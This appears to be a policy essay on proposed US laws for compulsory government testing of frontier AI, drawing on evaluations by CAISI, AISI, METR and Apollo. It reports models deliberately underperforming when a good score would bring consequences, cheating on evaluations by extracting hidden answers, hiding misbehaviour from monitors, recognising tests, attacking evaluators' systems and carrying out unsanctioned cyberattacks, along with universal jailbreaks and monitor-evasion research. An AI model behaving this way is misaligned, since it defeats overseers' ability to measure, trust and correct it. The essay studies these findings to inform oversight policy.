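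The Carnegie Endowment essay on "if-then" commitments suggests a useful experiment. Volunteers would attempt harmless laboratory work, and some could message a human expert playing the part of a future AI model. If the expert's advice hardly helped, a chatbot with the same knowledge probably would not help much either. The study doesn't need an AI model, so Congress could fund it without compelling any company to do anything.

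In Apollo's arithmetic test, the model failed questions in a scenario where its developers would act on a good score. A compulsory test that could end in a ban would create much the same scenario for every model that can tell what the test is for. The usual doubt about scheming tests, that nobody knows how often a model will meet a similar situation in ordinary use, therefore matters less for this result.

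The cyber finding needs no such inference, because the attack reached a real company. It is still uncertain how often a model will do this. Anthropic's first review found about one bad run in 23,500. If a model misbehaved at that rate everywhere, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need about 70,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Testers therefore build situations that make bad behaviour more likely. This helps them find it, but they learn little about how common it is.

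### Who found the problems

Gryphon questioned the chatbots while working for Anthropic. Apollo could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an ordinary customer, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test o1 before release. Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's technical report.

An opponent of the bills can fairly say that voluntary testing works, since it found these problems and the public heard about them. A sponsor can reply that Congress has seen only what the companies chose to release. The published findings fit both arguments equally well, so another alarming system card would not show which is right. Better evidence would show what the companies leave out, or what they do after a warning.

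METR, an independent evaluation group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it a version of the model with safeguards removed, the model's raw written reasoning, and information about misbehaviour inside the company. This is better access than most of the bills would guarantee. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its findings before publication. METR (2026) says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

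METR's main reassurance was that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing its misbehaviour, which suggested that the monitoring would catch worse misbehaviour too. METR published this on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and the staff on call let the test continue. METR was right that OpenAI could notice misbehaviour, but its evaluation of the model couldn't establish that people would respond properly.

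The third step is therefore strong for the cyber finding and weak for the biological one, where a developer commissioned the research and later added safeguards. Sponsors should also be careful about using system cards as evidence of negligence, because companies will publish less if they learn that Congress will hold candid reports against them. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, because companies could no longer protect themselves by saying nothing.

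### CAISI's published and unpublished work

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that day. Developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing.

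Its main published evaluations of 2025 and 2026 are about Chinese models:

- DeepSeek's models, September 2025. CAISI found significant security vulnerabilities.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026. It was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
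- GLM-5.2, July 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.
- Kimi K3, July 2026, tested with AISI. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

CAISI's testing is competent, and its GLM-5.2 report shows why a second opinion is useful. The developer, Z.ai, said the model's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, so no developer could have trained a model on the questions. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Mythos Preview by 14 percentage points on a well-known public test and by 38 points on CAISI's private one.

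CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and needed no one's permission to test it, so a legal duty to provide access would have added nothing. Such a duty matters for the leading American models, but CAISI has published few test results for them. In November and December 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then it has released some scores for American models, mostly as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones.

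In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) to let the centre publish its research where possible. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the following month, so the pause was either brief or did not cover Chinese models.

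Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found nothing or reported its findings privately. Outsiders can't tell which, so it is hard to argue from CAISI's record either that voluntary testing is enough or that CAISI deserves more power.

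### A small office with little influence

CAISI has about $15 million this year, roughly the revenue Anthropic took in every two hours in the third quarter. Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI employs roughly 100 people, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so CAISI probably has about 30.

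The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. A limited version that ran basic evaluations would cost $26 million. The administration's request, which is close to the lower figure, would raise the centre's core budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

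The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left after four days in April, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the best technical experts in Washington. It says they had little influence on the June decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI, although they seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline.

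Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The mandate mentions covert behaviour only in foreign systems. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test American models for scheming, but CAISI's published work contains little that would help the department do so.

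### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Private evaluators can't study these risks properly because much of the relevant information is classified. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter that distinguished harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

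This is the clearest case for the fourth step, because government scientists know which answers would help a bomb-maker, and no company can freely hire people with that knowledge. It is poor support for the fifth, since Anthropic cooperated without a law. The public learned how well the filter worked, but not how well the models had answered the classified questions. A mandate would not change that unless it required the department to give Congress the results, in a closed session if necessary.

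### What the British institute found

AISI has the best public record of any government tester. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has repeatedly found weaknesses that remained after developers had done their own work.

In the spring of 2026, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

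In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July, it described its attempts to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

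These results suggest that a government tester can find problems that developers miss. AISI can do this probably in part because it has the money and staff. It also helps that AISI publishes much of its work, which lets others check it and gives companies a reason to respond. US officials, by contrast, missed the weakness in Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers later reported. Government testing has a mixed record, so a law that funds a weak tester would mostly add paperwork.

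AISI has no power to compel anyone, but companies cooperate, partly because they get expert help. One of its researchers told The Star that the companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back. The institute's success is good evidence for the fourth step, but it makes the fifth harder to prove.

### When a model recognises the test

Apollo's arithmetic finding is weakest at the fourth step, because a model that can underperform in a company's test can also do so in the government's. Several newer models have also shown signs of recognising tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a standard test before release could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

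An AI agent can sometimes work out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A law that requires one agency to test every model could make that agency's tests easier to recognise.

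AISI has also looked for ways to detect deliberate underperformance. In late 2025 one group of researchers trained models to hide their abilities, and a second group tried ten methods of identifying those models but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct examples recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

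Testers can do that kind of training only if the developer gives them the weights or an equivalent service. For this purpose, S. 2938 is stronger than a law that only lets officials send questions to a finished product. Training records would also help officials, because they might show that a developer had trained a model on the tests.

### Results that depend on effort

A tester has to decide how long a model may work on each problem, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers tested leading models on hacking tasks and estimated the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that each model could complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, that length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

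If a law banned models that could complete ten-hour hacking tasks, the same model would pass when tested with the smaller token budget and fail with the larger one. No model that AISI tested could finish the simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The smaller budget also understated progress, since the upward trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

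Extra computing does not improve results on every test. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. That makes hacking tests especially sensitive to the computing budget, and Warner's S. 5061 is mainly about hacking.

Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt from its developer. On a public test of writing software exploits, it scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report, with a margin of about one point, and 24% in the joint report with AISI. AISI and its foreign counterparts had warned after an earlier joint exercise that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

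A testing law should therefore require officials to report results at several budgets, and to keep raising the budget until scores level off or the money runs out. The law would have to fund this testing, because an AI agent can use billions of tokens on a task that takes a person a week, and S. 2938 provides no new funding. It should also allow retesting after release, because computing gets cheaper and a criminal might be able to afford by December a result that was expensive to produce in January.

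These results also weaken the case for relying only on a training threshold such as 10^26 operations, because some of a model's ability depends on how much computing power its user buys.

### Cheating in tests

Models also cheat, and a tester who doesn't notice will misjudge them. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated in some attempts. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

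AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and says GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

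One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker defences.

CAISI has built a tool to search its old test records for cheating, and AISI's staff read records by hand before publishing capability results. These reviews take time, and AISI warns that evaluators under pressure to move quickly may not be able to check results properly. The 21 days in S. 5061 might be enough to run a set of tests but could be too short to read what the model did in them. A sensible law would set a deadline, with one limited extension for results that testers can't yet explain, and require developers to supply complete records of the model's reasoning.

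### No agreed pass mark

Even with perfect measurements, officials would have to decide how much danger to accept. CAISI's overall scores compare models with one another. A model that gains 400 points on its scale has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if it had solved half of a set of equally hard tasks, it would now solve about 91% of them. Officials can use the scale to say that a Chinese model is eight months behind another model, but not to judge whether either is safe to sell.

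Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Officials could disagree about whether this result was a reason to block the model, since better models were already on sale.

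The Carnegie Endowment essay recommends acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, to leave room for error. That is prudent, but someone still has to decide how far below that level to act. Until experts agree on such limits, Congress would do better to impose duties that increase with the seriousness of the test results. A worrying score could require stronger safeguards, a second test or a written explanation, and officials could reserve a ban for an extreme case with strong evidence. S. 2938 sets no pass mark, which is appropriate given the current state of the science.

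### What a legal duty would add

METR and AISI have already obtained models without safeguards, private reasoning and access to internal monitors on request. Mandatory testing therefore has to do more than give competent testers access to cooperative companies' products. It could do so in three situations.

Mandatory testing could let officials check whether a developer has fixed a known flaw. AISI found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards but couldn't confirm that OpenAI had fixed it. A law could require a developer to give testers a working copy of the exact version it intends to release, and to delay the release for a few days while they repeat the attack.

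Mandatory testing could also keep the government's access to models stable. CAISI's older agreements with developers have already changed to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. Either side could seek different terms again, or a company could withdraw just when its models became most worrying.

The cyber finding gives the actual bills the least support in the third situation, where a company keeps a model to itself. The first four steps hold up fairly well for the Hugging Face attack, but an unreleased prototype did most of the damage, and neither S. 5061 nor S. 2938 would have alerted officials to it. MIRI had pointed out this gap in S. 2938 eight months before the attack.

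To inform Congress, the law would have to do more than place a duty on developers. It would also have to require the tester to report to Congress on a fixed schedule, with a public summary, which S. 2938 lacks. In June 2026 the White House reportedly stopped CAISI's public reports, and no obligation on a company would have prevented that.

Mandatory testing could also make companies less open. METR supported trying out this kind of evaluation without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship. OpenAI voluntarily told METR about embarrassing incidents, but a company that expects a fine might have its lawyers approve every sentence it shares. Congress could limit this effect by punishing developers for hiding problems, not for finding them.

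*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that government auditors work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, and that officials regularly interview employees. Inspectors could learn about internal models and see how staff respond to alarms, which test scores don't show. Of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this proposal, but it would give this kind of access to private verifiers instead of officials.
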